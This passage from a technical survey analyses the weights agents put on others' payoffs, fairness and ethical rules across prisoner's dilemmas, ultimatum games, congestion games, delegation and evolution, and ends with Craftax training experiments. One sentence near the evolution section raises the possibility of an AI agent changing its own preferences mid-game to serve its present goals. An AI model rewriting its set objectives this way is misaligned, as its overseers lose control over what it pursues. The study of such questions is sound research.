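The coefficient α measures envy and β measures guilt, both relative to own payoff, which has a coefficient of 1. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. A player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would pay a dollar to make a richer opponent lose 1.25 dollars.

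In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation still gives a utility of 3 and mutual defection 1, because the payoffs are equal. Defecting against a cooperator gives 5 − 5β, and cooperating with a defector gives −5α. Cooperation is therefore the best response to a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4. Against a defector, the agent always defects, because −5α cannot exceed 1.

The guilt threshold equals the upper threshold for altruism, and rearranging the formula shows why. When the agent is ahead, its utility is

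x − β(x − y) = (1 − β)x + βy

This is the objective of an altruist with ω = β. When the agent is behind, its utility is (1 + α)x − αy, which puts a negative weight on the other's payoff. An inequity-averse agent thus behaves altruistically towards those who have less and spitefully towards those who have more.

If both agents have guilt above 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. The weights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better when

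p > (1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1)

With α = β = 0.6, the agent must be more than 80 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Increasing α to 2 raises this threshold to about 92 per cent, because envy makes it worse to be the only cooperator. Within the limits that Fehr and Schmidt set, the threshold is always above two-thirds. Two agents that begin by defecting, as untrained agents might, could therefore keep defecting however strong their guilt.

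Inequity aversion protects an agent from a selfish opponent. The inequity-averse agent defects and both get 1, whereas the altruist gets 0 and its opponent gets 5. The total is therefore lower, at 2 instead of 5. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in larger groups a single selfish player can, under some conditions, lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if they care a great deal about equality.

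### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

A third kind of agent pays no attention to the other player's payoff. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person whose preferences combine selfishness with a form of morality: doing what would be right, in terms of payoffs, if everyone else did likewise. They arrived at these preferences by asking which ones evolution would favour. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, later used them as a training target for language models. Let π(a, b) be the payoff from playing a against an opponent who plays b. The utility of "homo moralis" is

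(1 − ω) π(a, b) + ω π(a, a)

The second term is what the agent would earn against a copy of itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the opponent does. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − ω) + ω = 5 − 4ω, so the agent cooperates if ω > 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating scores 3ω and defecting scores 1, so the agent cooperates if ω > 1/3. As with altruism, an agent whose weight is between the two thresholds does the opposite of its opponent, and an agent whose weight is above both cooperates even with an opponent that exploits it.

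These thresholds apply to an agent that must choose one move or the other. An agent that can randomise changes its behaviour gradually as the weight rises. Two copies that each cooperate with probability x earn 1 + 3x − x² on average. At x = 0.5 this is 2.25, more than the 2 halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, because the copies sometimes make different moves and then average 2.5. Mixing moves therefore has some value to this agent. Against a cooperator, it begins to cooperate occasionally at ω = 0.4 and cooperates every time only from ω = 2/3. Against a defector, the corresponding weights are 0.25 and 0.5. Two such agents with ω = 0.5 are in equilibrium when each cooperates two-thirds of the time.

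The stag hunt distinguishes the three second values more clearly. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, every agent considered here cooperates (hunts the stag) if its partner does. The table shows when each agent also cooperates with a partner that defects.

| Second value | Cooperates with a cooperator (prisoner's dilemma) | Cooperates with a defector (prisoner's dilemma) | Hunts stag with a hare hunter |
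|---|---|---|---|
| Other's payoff | ω > 0.4 | ω > 0.2 | ω > 2/3 |
| Inequity aversion | β > 0.4 | Never | Never |
| Universal rule | ω > 1/2 | ω > 1/3 | ω > 1/2 |

Two altruists with weights of 0.6 always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can remain stuck hunting hares because neither helps the other enough by hunting the stag alone. Agents that follow the universal rule with the same weight cannot get stuck. One such agent is enough to get a selfish partner to hunt the stag too, since the partner's best response to a committed stag hunter is to join the hunt. A weight that leads to exploitation in one game can therefore benefit both players in another.

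### Envy and guilt in the ultimatum game

Fehr and Schmidt's formula also shows how one agent's weight can determine another agent's apparent generosity. In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s of less than half is behind by 1 − 2s. Its utility from accepting is s − α(1 − 2s), and its utility from refusing is zero. It accepts if

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

At this share, the responder is indifferent and is assumed to accept. The smallest acceptable offer is 0.2 for α = 1/3, 0.3 for α = 0.75 and about 0.44 for α = 4. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. The responder always accepts an offer of half or more. If the offer is above half, the responder would receive the larger part, and it could make the payoffs equal only by rejecting the offer, which would destroy the whole sum.

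A selfish proposer that knows the responder's α offers the smallest share the responder will accept. If α = 0.75, it offers 0.3 and keeps 0.7. The responder earns 0.3 more than a selfish responder would, but its utility is still zero because its envy penalty equals the 0.3 it earns.

Guilt on the proposer's side has no effect until it is quite strong. A proposer that offers s and stays ahead has a utility of

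(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = 1 − β − (1 − 2β)s

If β is below 0.5, this falls as s rises, so the proposer offers the responder's minimum, as a selfish proposer would. If β is above 0.5, it offers half. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent among all offers from the responder's minimum to half. A proposer with β = 0.45 is therefore willing to cooperate with another cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma but behaves selfishly in the ultimatum game.

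If the proposer does not know how envious the responder is, it must weigh a larger share against the risk of refusal. Suppose half of all responders are selfish and half have α = 4. A selfish proposer that offers nothing keeps an average of 0.5 of the sum, because only the selfish responders accept. If it offers 4/9, every responder accepts and the proposer keeps about 0.56. It therefore makes the nearly equal offer to everyone, including the selfish responders who would have accepted an offer of zero.

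Competition can make the weights almost irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt consider one proposer facing several responders, with the offer going to one at random if more than one accepts. An envious responder can no longer ensure equality by refusing, because another may accept. If every responder has α = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the highest possible equilibrium offer is 0.3 with one responder, 0.25 with two and about 0.12 with nine. It is zero if even one responder has no envy. In an experiment they cite, 71 per cent of competing responders were willing to accept an offer of nothing by the fifth and last round.

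### When a higher weight defeats its purpose

For a single agent in a fixed environment, raising the weight on the second value can never lower that value. This may not hold when someone else responds to the agent, as an example with invented payoffs shows. A recipient chooses to work or stay idle, and a donor sees the choice and then decides whether to give. The donor's second value is the total payoff of both.

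| Recipient | Donor | Payoffs of donor and recipient | Total | Donor's weighted sum at ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Gives nothing | 6, 2 | 8 | **7.8** |
| Works | Gives | 3, 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Idles | Gives nothing | 6, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Idles | Gives | 3, 3.5 | 6.5 | **6.15** |

A donor that puts a weight of 0.9 on total payoff produces a smaller total here than a selfish donor. A selfish donor never gives, so the recipient gets 2 from working and 0 from idling. It works, and the total is 8. The donor with a weight of 0.9 gives nothing to a recipient that works but helps one that idles, because helping raises its objective from 6 to 6.15. The recipient now gets 3.5 from idling and only 2 from working, so it idles and the total falls to 6.5.

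The change happens at ω = 6/7 (about 0.86), where the donor becomes willing to give to an idle recipient. Raising the weight further does not help, because even a donor with ω = 1 would make the same choices. Once the recipient has idled, the total is higher with a gift.

This is consistent with the single-agent proof. If the recipient always idled, a higher weight would raise the total from 6 to 6.5, and if it always worked, the total would be 8 at every weight. The loss comes entirely from the recipient's change of policy. Economists call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, which James Buchanan named in 1975. The prospect of help weakens the recipient's reason to avoid needing it.

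The donor would do better if it could commit in advance to giving nothing. Without that commitment, a threat to give nothing isn't credible, because the donor prefers to give once the recipient has idled. Learning is unlikely to solve this problem, because a recipient that explores will sometimes idle by chance. The donor will learn that giving is then its best action, and the recipient will learn to expect a gift.

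Whether the weight has defeated its purpose also depends on how the designer describes that purpose. The donor's objective equals its own payoff plus 0.9 times the recipient's. A designer could write the same objective as a weight of about 0.47 on the recipient's payoff alone, and by that measure the second value rises from 2 to 3.5. The donor behaves the same way under both descriptions, and under both it does worse by its combined objective, ending with 6.15 when it could have had 7.8.

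### Pareto-Nash equilibria

So far each agent has had a known weight. A more general question is which outcomes could be stable for at least some combination of weights. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, answer this for games with finitely many players, states, actions and steps. They define a Pareto-Nash equilibrium as a set of policies in which no agent, by changing only its own policy, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the weighted games in which every agent gives every objective a positive weight, though the weights may differ between agents.

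One half of the proof assumes a Nash equilibrium of a weighted game with positive weights. If an agent could change its policy to improve one objective without harming any other, its weighted sum would rise. Its original policy would then not be a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

For the other half, Lin and colleagues start from a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and look for weights that support it. They fix the policies of all agents but one, which leaves that agent with a single-agent problem. The average outcomes it can attain, each with one number per objective, form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. The agent's equilibrium outcome is Pareto-optimal within this polytope, and every Pareto-optimal point of a polytope maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive. Repeating the argument for each agent gives weights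 for all of them.

The result depends on the set of outcomes having flat faces. On a round disk, the point furthest to the right is Pareto-optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only if the vertical objective has a weight of exactly zero. Mathematicians had already established the result for games played in a single move, where the corners of the set come from single actions and randomising between them fills in the rest. In a game with many steps, average outcomes are not linear in a policy's probabilities. Lin and colleagues therefore describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state at each step. The rules of the game put finitely many linear constraints on these frequencies, and average outcomes are linear in the frequencies, so the set of outcomes is again a polytope.

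Because of the theorem, any method that solves ordinary games can find a Pareto-Nash equilibrium once someone has chosen positive weights. The theorem also implies that such an equilibrium always exists in finite games where players may randomise, because every such game with a single reward has a Nash equilibrium.

However, Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be a very weak guide to good outcomes. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has two objectives, its own payoff and the other agent's. Whatever the other agent does, switching from defection to cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff and raises the other's. Neither agent can therefore change its policy to improve one objective without worsening the other, so every pair of policies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and only the weights distinguish between outcomes. Even mutual defection is an equilibrium, although both agents would gain if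 they switched to cooperation together.

Fixed weights may still allow more than one solution, as in the example of the two agents with weights of 0.3. Lin and colleagues note that a solver may return only one of several equilibria. In one of their simulations, two predators that learned independently sometimes settled into a convention in which only one hunted, regardless of their weights.

An agent that puts all its weight on the second value and exactly zero on payoff may forgo payoff even when taking it would not reduce the second value. For example, if one action gives 0 on both objectives and another gives 1 on payoff and 0 on the second value, the agent is indifferent between them. When some weights are zero, an equilibrium guarantees only that no agent could improve all its objectives at once. A designer who wants an agent to ignore payoff except as a tie-breaker should therefore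 give payoff a small positive weight.

### Games without an equilibrium

Everything above relies on weighted sums, but an agent may instead have a non-linear utility, such as one that rewards a balance between objectives. As with the delivery company, it then matters whether the agent applies the utility before averaging (ESR) or after (SER). *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two criteria give the same equilibria when utilities are linear. With non-linear utilities, an equilibrium may not exist under SER, but one always exists under ESR because each outcome has a single utility and the game is an ordinary one.

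They show this with games in which two agents receive the same pair of rewards but value it differently. In the smallest game, each agent chooses left or right. If both choose left, the rewards are 4 on the first objective and 0 on the second, written (4, 0). If both choose right, the rewards are (0, 4), and if the agents differ, they are (2, 2). Agent A's utility is the sum of the squares of the two average rewards, which favors lopsided rewards, while agent B's is their product, which favors balanced ones.

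Suppose A chooses left. B restores the balance by choosing right, which gives (2, 2). A then does better by switching to right, which gives (0, 4), so B switches to left, and the cycle continues. Randomising would end the cycle in an ordinary game of this kind, such as matching pennies, but it cannot do so here. If B chooses each side half the time, A gets an average of (3, 1) or (1, 3) by sticking to one side, and either has a utility of 9 + 1 = 10. Tossing a coin would give A an average of (2, 2), with a utility of only 8. A therefore never randomises, and B always has a reason to respond to whichever side A picks.

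Rădulescu and colleagues show that when a shared signal recommends a move to each agent, the recommendations can be stable if each agent judges its average rewards separately for each recommendation it receives. In this game, if the signal recommends each of the four combinations of moves equally often, neither agent gains by switching to another single move. But their definition of stability considers only such switches. Agent B, with average rewards of (3, 1) and a utility of 3, could toss a coin to choose its move and get (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If the agents average over all recommendations, even this weaker stability disappears.

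Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) show in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* that an equilibrium under SER always exists if every agent's utility is continuous and quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Agent B's utility satisfies this condition because the rewards in the game are never negative, but agent A's does not. The utility of the delivery company that judged a schedule by its worse-served client also satisfies it. The guarantee does not cover a utility that drops suddenly when an agent misses a target, because such a utility is not continuous.

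The proof treats each randomised policy as a single action in a larger game with infinitely many actions. An older theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such a game if each player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave in its own action. Ropke and colleagues also show that a game may have no equilibrium if every agent's utility is convex instead. In their example, two agents have two actions each, and each agent's utility is the sum of the squares of its average rewards. Neither agent ever gains by randomising, and in each of the four outcomes one agent has a utility of 1 and can get 4 by switching actions.

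Even when equilibria exist under both criteria, they may differ. Ropke and colleagues describe a small gym shared by a casual visitor, who always runs, and an athlete, who wants a balance of fitness and strength. The athlete's utility is the product of the two benefits. Running gives (4, 1) and lifting gives (1, 4), so each session has a utility of 4. An athlete who judges sessions one at a time has no reason to vary them, but one who judges the average benefits does best by splitting sessions evenly, for an average of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25. A designer who converts each session into a single reward before training would therefore never produce an athlete who prefers to alternate, whatever weights or units the designer chose for the two benefits.

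## Mixed populations, and who gains from setting the weights: theory

Large populations usually contain agents with different weights, and most theory about such mixtures comes from the study of traffic. In a congestion game, each player chooses a shared resource, such as a road, that becomes slower or more expensive as more players choose it.

Suppose many drivers travel between the same two towns. The highway takes one hour however busy it is, and a shortcut takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. The shortcut is never slower than the highway, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone travels for an hour. If half of them took the highway, the average would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy here is the total travel time in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, which is 1 / 0.75, or 4/3. With selfish drivers,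 it is at most 4/3 on any network where the delay on each road is constant or rises linearly with traffic.

A driver who joins the shortcut spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours to the other drivers' journeys. With a weight of ω on other people's delay, the driver compares (1 − ω)x + ωx = x for the shortcut with 1 − ω for the highway. If all drivers have this weight, a share of 1 − ω takes the shortcut and the average journey lasts (1 − ω)² + ω hours. This falls from 1 hour at ω = 0 to 0.75 at ω = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at ω = 1, where everyone avoids the shortcut so as not to delay anyone else. Research on congestion usually uses the word "altruist" only for a driver with ω = 0.5, who counts everyone's time equally.

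A mixture of types causes no problems on these two roads. If 30 per cent of the drivers are altruists, they take the highway, the rest take the shortcut, and the average travel time is 0.79 hours. The average falls further as the share of altruists rises, until they make up half the traffic and it reaches 0.75 hours.

### Detours that help nobody

A third road can change this result. In an example from Brown (2020), *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, half the drivers, group A, cannot use one of the roads.

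| Road | Hours | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Both groups |
| 2 | 2x | Both groups |
| 3 | 1 | Group B only |

If everyone is selfish, group A uses road 2, which then takes one hour, and group B uses road 3. The average is one hour, and no other arrangement is faster.

Now suppose that group A becomes altruistic. Each of its drivers spends an hour on road 2 and adds another hour in total to the journeys of others there, so road 2 now seems as bad to them as road 1, which takes two hours. In the worst equilibrium, group A moves to road 1 and group B takes its place on road 2. Group B still travels for an hour, group A travels for two, and the average rises to 1.5 hours. The altruists travel an hour longer and nobody else's journey gets shorter, because each altruist assessed the switch as if the other drivers would stay where they were.

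The result does not depend on the tie between roads 1 and 2. If road 1 took 1.9 hours, altruists would strictly prefer it whenever road 2 was half full, and selfish drivers would refill road 2 whenever it was less than half full. The bad outcome would then be the only equilibrium, with an average travel time of 1.45 hours.

Brown proves that total travel time in mixed traffic is at most 1.5 times that in all-selfish traffic when delays are linear and the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side. If the smaller of the two groups makes up a share m of the traffic, the worst ratio is 1 + m, which peaks at an even split. Selfish drivers as a group never lose time when others become altruistic, so the altruists bear the whole loss. When altruists are few, the damage is limited because an altruist will accept a road only up to twice as slow as the alternative. When selfish drivers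 are few, it is limited because they cannot fill all the space that the altruists leave.

The worst-case harm grows when delays rise more steeply with traffic. For delays that rise with the fourth power of traffic, Brown's worst ratio, which compares mixed traffic with selfish traffic, is 3, while the price of anarchy, which compares selfish traffic with the optimum, is about 2.15. Both are worst cases over many networks, so a half-altruistic population is not always worse than a selfish one, as the two-road example shows.

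### When altruists help

In the three-road example, the harm disappears if group A may also use road 3. The altruists then move there instead of to road 1, and the average travel time stays at one hour. If three-quarters of all drivers are altruists, it falls to 0.875 hours, the best possible. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that adding altruists never increases total delay on networks of the kind Brown studied if every driver may use every route. The simplest case is a set of roads that run side by side between two points, like the highway and the shortcut. On more complex networks, altruists can increase total delay even if every route is open to everyone.

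So far each driver has been too small to affect traffic noticeably. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study games with a limited number of players, each of whom adds to the delay. In the simplest of these games, every player picks one resource from the same list, and delays are linear. If a share α of the players are altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

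(4 − 2α) / (3 − α)

This falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half are altruists and 1 when all are.

The bound covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Suppose two players choose between two roads, and each road's delay equals the number of players on it. If both toss a coin, the average delay is 1.5, but it would be 1 if they took different roads. Altruism does not help, because the other player is equally likely to be on either road, so both choices cause them the same expected delay. As the number of players grows, with as many roads as players, the ratio of the average delay to the lowest possible one approaches 2 at any level of altruism.

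Altruism can also keep players in a bad equilibrium. Suppose two companies share a warehouse that costs 3, although one costing 1 would serve both. A company that moves out alone pays 1 instead of 1.5, but leaves the other paying 3 instead of 1.5. A selfish company moves, the other follows, and each ends up paying 0.5. If both companies put a weight above 0.25 on each other's costs, neither moves first, because the harm to the other counts for more than its own saving. As their weights approach 0.5, there is no limit to how expensive the shared warehouse can be without either company moving.

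Moving together is also an equilibrium, so the best outcome remains available while the worst becomes more stable. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) shows that this happens in congestion games with linear delays if players may have different options and each may use several resources at once. For players who all have the same weight, the table uses formulas that Bilò proves or cites to give the greatest possible total delay in the worst and best equilibria, as a multiple of the optimum.

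| Weight on others' delay (ω) | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 6.00 | 2.10 |

Up to ω = 0.5, a higher weight makes the best equilibrium better and the worst one worse, so whether raising the weight helps depends on which equilibrium the agents learn. Above 0.5, where players care more about each of the others than about themselves, both figures rise without limit.

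Whether a population gains from altruists thus depends on whether everyone has the same options, how the network is structured, whether players randomise and which equilibrium they reach. It also depends on the payoffs. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study populations in which everyone chooses between two actions, such as cooperating and defecting. They prove that altruists can lower the average payoff only if that payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate and there are enough altruists.

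Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 22, 21, 20 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 20 − 17u + 18u². The average is 20 when everyone defects and 21 when everyone cooperates, but only about 16 when 47 per cent cooperate. At that lowest point, a small change in either direction has no effect on the average, so altruists are indifferent and the population can be in equilibrium with an average 20 per cent lower than if everyone defected. This is weaker evidence of harm than the road example because the equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 1 + 3u − u², which rises until everyone cooperates, so altruists can only help.

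### How much weight a game requires

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how far a game sets private interest against the common good. They add α times the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff. The game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 and lowers the players' total payoff from 6 to 5. The selfishness level is the ratio of the gain to the loss, 2 / 1 = 2. Apt and Schäfer's formula, α / (1 + 2α), converts this to a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff, which is the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator.

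In a public-goods game where a central fund doubles all contributions and shares them equally, the selfishness level is 0.5 with four players and 0.8 with ten. The corresponding weights on others' payoffs are 0.25 and about 0.31. The weight must be higher in a larger group because each contributor gets back less of what it puts in.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including competition between firms that choose how much to produce. If firms start from the outputs that maximise joint profit and one produces slightly more, its own profit rises roughly in proportion to the increase, while joint profit falls in proportion to the square of the increase. As with the norm that an agent could bend to any degree, a small enough increase is therefore worthwhile for any firm except one that cares only about joint profit (ω = 0.5).

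The selfishness level does not predict whether agents will find the good outcome. It is zero in the stag hunt because hunting together is already an equilibrium, but agents may still get stuck hunting hares. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the self-interest level. Agents agree to keep a share s of their own rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.6, so each agent must give away 40 per cent of its rewards.

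For games too complex to solve on paper, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They start with ones that have learned to act selfishly and reduce s step by step until the group does about as well as it can. In one of their seven-agent environments, the total reward rose from 295 to 540 when s fell from 33 to 29 per cent, and further reductions made no significant difference.

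### Owners who choose the weights

A weight that is good for the group may be bad for the owner who sets it. Suppose two owners each choose a weight of 0, 0.3 or 0.5 on the other player's payoff for an agent that will play the prisoner's dilemma. A weight of 0 earns an owner at least as much as any other weight, whatever the other owner chooses. But if both choose 0, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both chose 0.5, so the choice of weights is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Inequity aversion is a safer choice, because an agent with enough guilt can cooperate with agents like itself without being exploited by a selfish agent.

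Owners may also gain by giving their agents goals that the owners do not share. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985, and in 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modeled competing firms whose owners pay their managers partly for profit and partly for sales.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 60 to make. If a manager's pay puts a weight of ω on sales revenue and 1 − ω on profit, the manager maximises

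(1 − ω)(price − 60) × output + ω × price × output = [price − 60(1 − ω)] × output

The manager therefore behaves like a profit maximiser whose unit cost is only 60(1 − ω). The table shows the equilibrium for three pairs of contracts.

| Weights on sales | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20, 20 | 80 | 400, 400 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 30, 15 | 75 | 450, 225 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 24, 24 | 72 | 288, 288 |

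The first owner raises profit from 400 to 450 by giving the manager a contract that puts weight on sales as well as profit. Profit rises because the rival responds to the more aggressive competitor by cutting its output from 20 to 15. If the rival kept producing 20, the first firm's output of 30 would earn only 300. But the second owner has the same incentive. When both choose their best contracts, each puts a weight of 0.2 on sales and earns 288, while customers gain from the lower price.

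The direction of the best distortion depends on how rivals respond. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with similar but not identical products compete by setting prices, owners want managers who are less aggressive than profit maximisers, because a higher price from one firm encourages the other to raise its price too.

Delegation also helps the owner only if the rival responds to the contract. If the rival can neither see the contract nor learn its effects, the contract cannot change the rival's output, and the owner does best with a manager who maximises only profit.

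### Misreporting to one's own agent

Learning agents can respond to a contract they have never seen. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies owners who each enter private information, such as a production cost, into software that plays a game repeatedly on their behalf. The agents use regret-minimising algorithms, which in the long run earn at least about as much as the best single action would have against the same opponents. In the duopoly, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium of the game the owners reported, whether or not the reports are true.

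An owner who reports a cost of 45 instead of 60 gets the same result as one who puts a weight of 0.25 on sales. Kolumbus and Nisan derive the same profits as in the table, but in different units: 1/36 for each owner if both are honest, 1/32 for an owner who misreports alone, and 1/50 each if both misreport as much as is worthwhile. An owner gains by deceiving an agent that performs its task correctly because the owner can foresee how the opponent will adapt, while the agent treats the opponent's behaviour as given.

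Mutual misreporting does not always hurt the owners. In another of their examples, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and both owners do better when both misreport than when both are honest. In games resembling matching pennies, each owner can gain by misreporting alone, but if both misreport, their payoffs return to the honest level. The companion paper *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) shows that in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can gain by exaggerating the item's value to its own agent. Economists value this format because bidders who act for themselves have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

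Misreporting can also undermine a rule about weights. Suppose a regulator requires all agents to put a ratio weight of 1 on fairness. An owner could double the payoffs reported to the agent without changing the fairness reward. This would reduce the effective ratio weight to 0.5, even though the formula stays the same.

### Which weights survive

Even if nobody chooses the weights, competition may select them. In models of the evolution of preferences, agents act on their objectives, but their material payoffs determine how many copies of each type appear in the next generation. An altruistic type can therefore spread only if its agents earn more material payoff than the other types.

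In 1998 Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed that altruism can survive this test when one player's effort makes the other's more productive. For example, suppose two partners choose efforts x and y. The first earns x(60 + 2y/3 − x) and the second earns y(60 + 2x/3 − y). Altruists put a ratio weight of 0.5 on their partner's payoff, which is equivalent to ω = 1/3. Each partner can see whether the other is an altruist.

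| Own type | Partner's type | Own effort | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 45 | 2,025 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 54 | 2,052 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 48 | 2,304 |
| Altruist | Altruist | 60 | 2,400 |

The altruist earns more than a selfish agent would with either kind of partner, because its extra effort leads the partner to work harder too, and this gain outweighs the loss from the effort itself. In the duopoly, a rival responds to higher output by cutting back, so the advantage goes to a spiteful firm instead. The weight that survives is −1/3 on the rival's profit, and each firm earns 337.5 instead of the 400 it would earn if both were selfish.

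If partners cannot see each other's types, altruism loses its advantage. A lone altruist among selfish agents works harder, but its partners still choose 45, and it earns about 1,969 instead of 2,025. A lone selfish agent among altruists earns 2,500 instead of 2,400. Selfish agents can therefore invade a population of altruists, but not the reverse.

In Alger and Weibull's 2013 model, agents cannot see each other's preferences, but similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. A rare newcomer meets its own type with probability σ and an established agent otherwise. If newcomers play a and everyone else plays b, a newcomer's expected payoff is (1 − σ)π(a, b) + σπ(a, a). Homo moralis is an agent that puts weight ω on the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and its objective matches this expression when ω = σ. Alger and Weibull prove that evolution favours exactly this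 weight. Under purely random matching, σ is zero and selfishness survives.

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) returns to visible preferences. Agents know exactly how altruistic their opponents are and play the Nash equilibrium of the game, using the payoffs as each agent values them. An agent can therefore treat selfish and altruistic opponents differently, which protects it in a way that unconditional cooperation would not.

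Preferences may be easier to observe in software agents, but also easier to change. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of which preferences evolution would select among agents that base their moves on predictions of what other agents will do. It also raises the possibility that an agent could change its own preferences partway through a game because pursuing different goals later would better serve its present ones. Such an agent would be both the owner and the manager in the delegation problem.

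## Experiments with one agent: penalties, constraints and per-episode limits

In the civility game, a designer could calculate every threshold weight because only three policies mattered. Nobody can do this for a large game or a robot, so researchers train agents at several settings and count what the agents do. Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training an agent to follow an ethical rule. The four methods have similar average results but differ in their worst episodes.

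### A survival game with ethical rules

Craftax is a fast survival game in which an agent gathers resources, develops better tools and deals with hostile creatures across procedurally generated levels. The game rewards achievements and good health. Singh and colleagues added one rule at a time, each meant to forbid something profitable. The no-killing rule protects cows, bats and snails, which are easy food, though the agent can grow plants instead. The sustainability rule allows eight units of wood per episode and counts each further unit as a violation. The proportional-force rule forbids killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away and treats closer kills as self-defence.

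Each violation carries a basic penalty of 10 points, which the four methods use differently.

| Method | What the agent is trained to do | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Maximise game reward minus penalties | Episode ends at the first violation, at the fourth, or not at all |
| Weighted sum | The same, with the penalty multiplied by w | w = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 |
| Constraint | Maximise game reward while average violations stay within a limit (by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier) | 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per episode |
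| Per-episode limit | Earn credit for game reward only in episodes that stay within a limit | 0, 1, 2 or 4 per episode |

The study had 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting that differed only in their random numbers. Every agent had the same network and learning settings. For testing, the researchers put all the trained agents in a version of the game that only counted violations, and recorded about 2,400 episodes per setting. They wrote their own counter because the game's achievement record includes only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would have looked the same as one that killed a single cow.

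### Similar averages, different worst episodes

Without any rule, the agent scored 37.1 and killed a protected creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Bringing kills close to zero lowered the score to about 31 or 32 under every method, a loss of roughly 16 per cent. At intermediate settings, every method achieved the same mean return for a given mean level of violations.

Theory predicts this, since no method can beat a well-tuned weighted sum on averages if policies can randomise. If a method appears to, the weighted sum was probably badly tuned. A per-episode limit can only do better in how violations are distributed across episodes, which a mean does not show.

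The next table compares three agents with similar returns under the no-killing rule. The mean kill counts are estimates based on the shares of episodes with one, two, and three or more kills.

| Agent | Return | Mean kills per episode | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint, average of 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
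| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 0.9 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The cleanest comparison is between the agents with the per-episode limit and those with the constraint, because they match on return and mean kills. The agents with the limit had more than one kill in about a third as many episodes as those with the constraint. The difference in the worst tenth of episodes is small but statistically significant, even with only three runs each.

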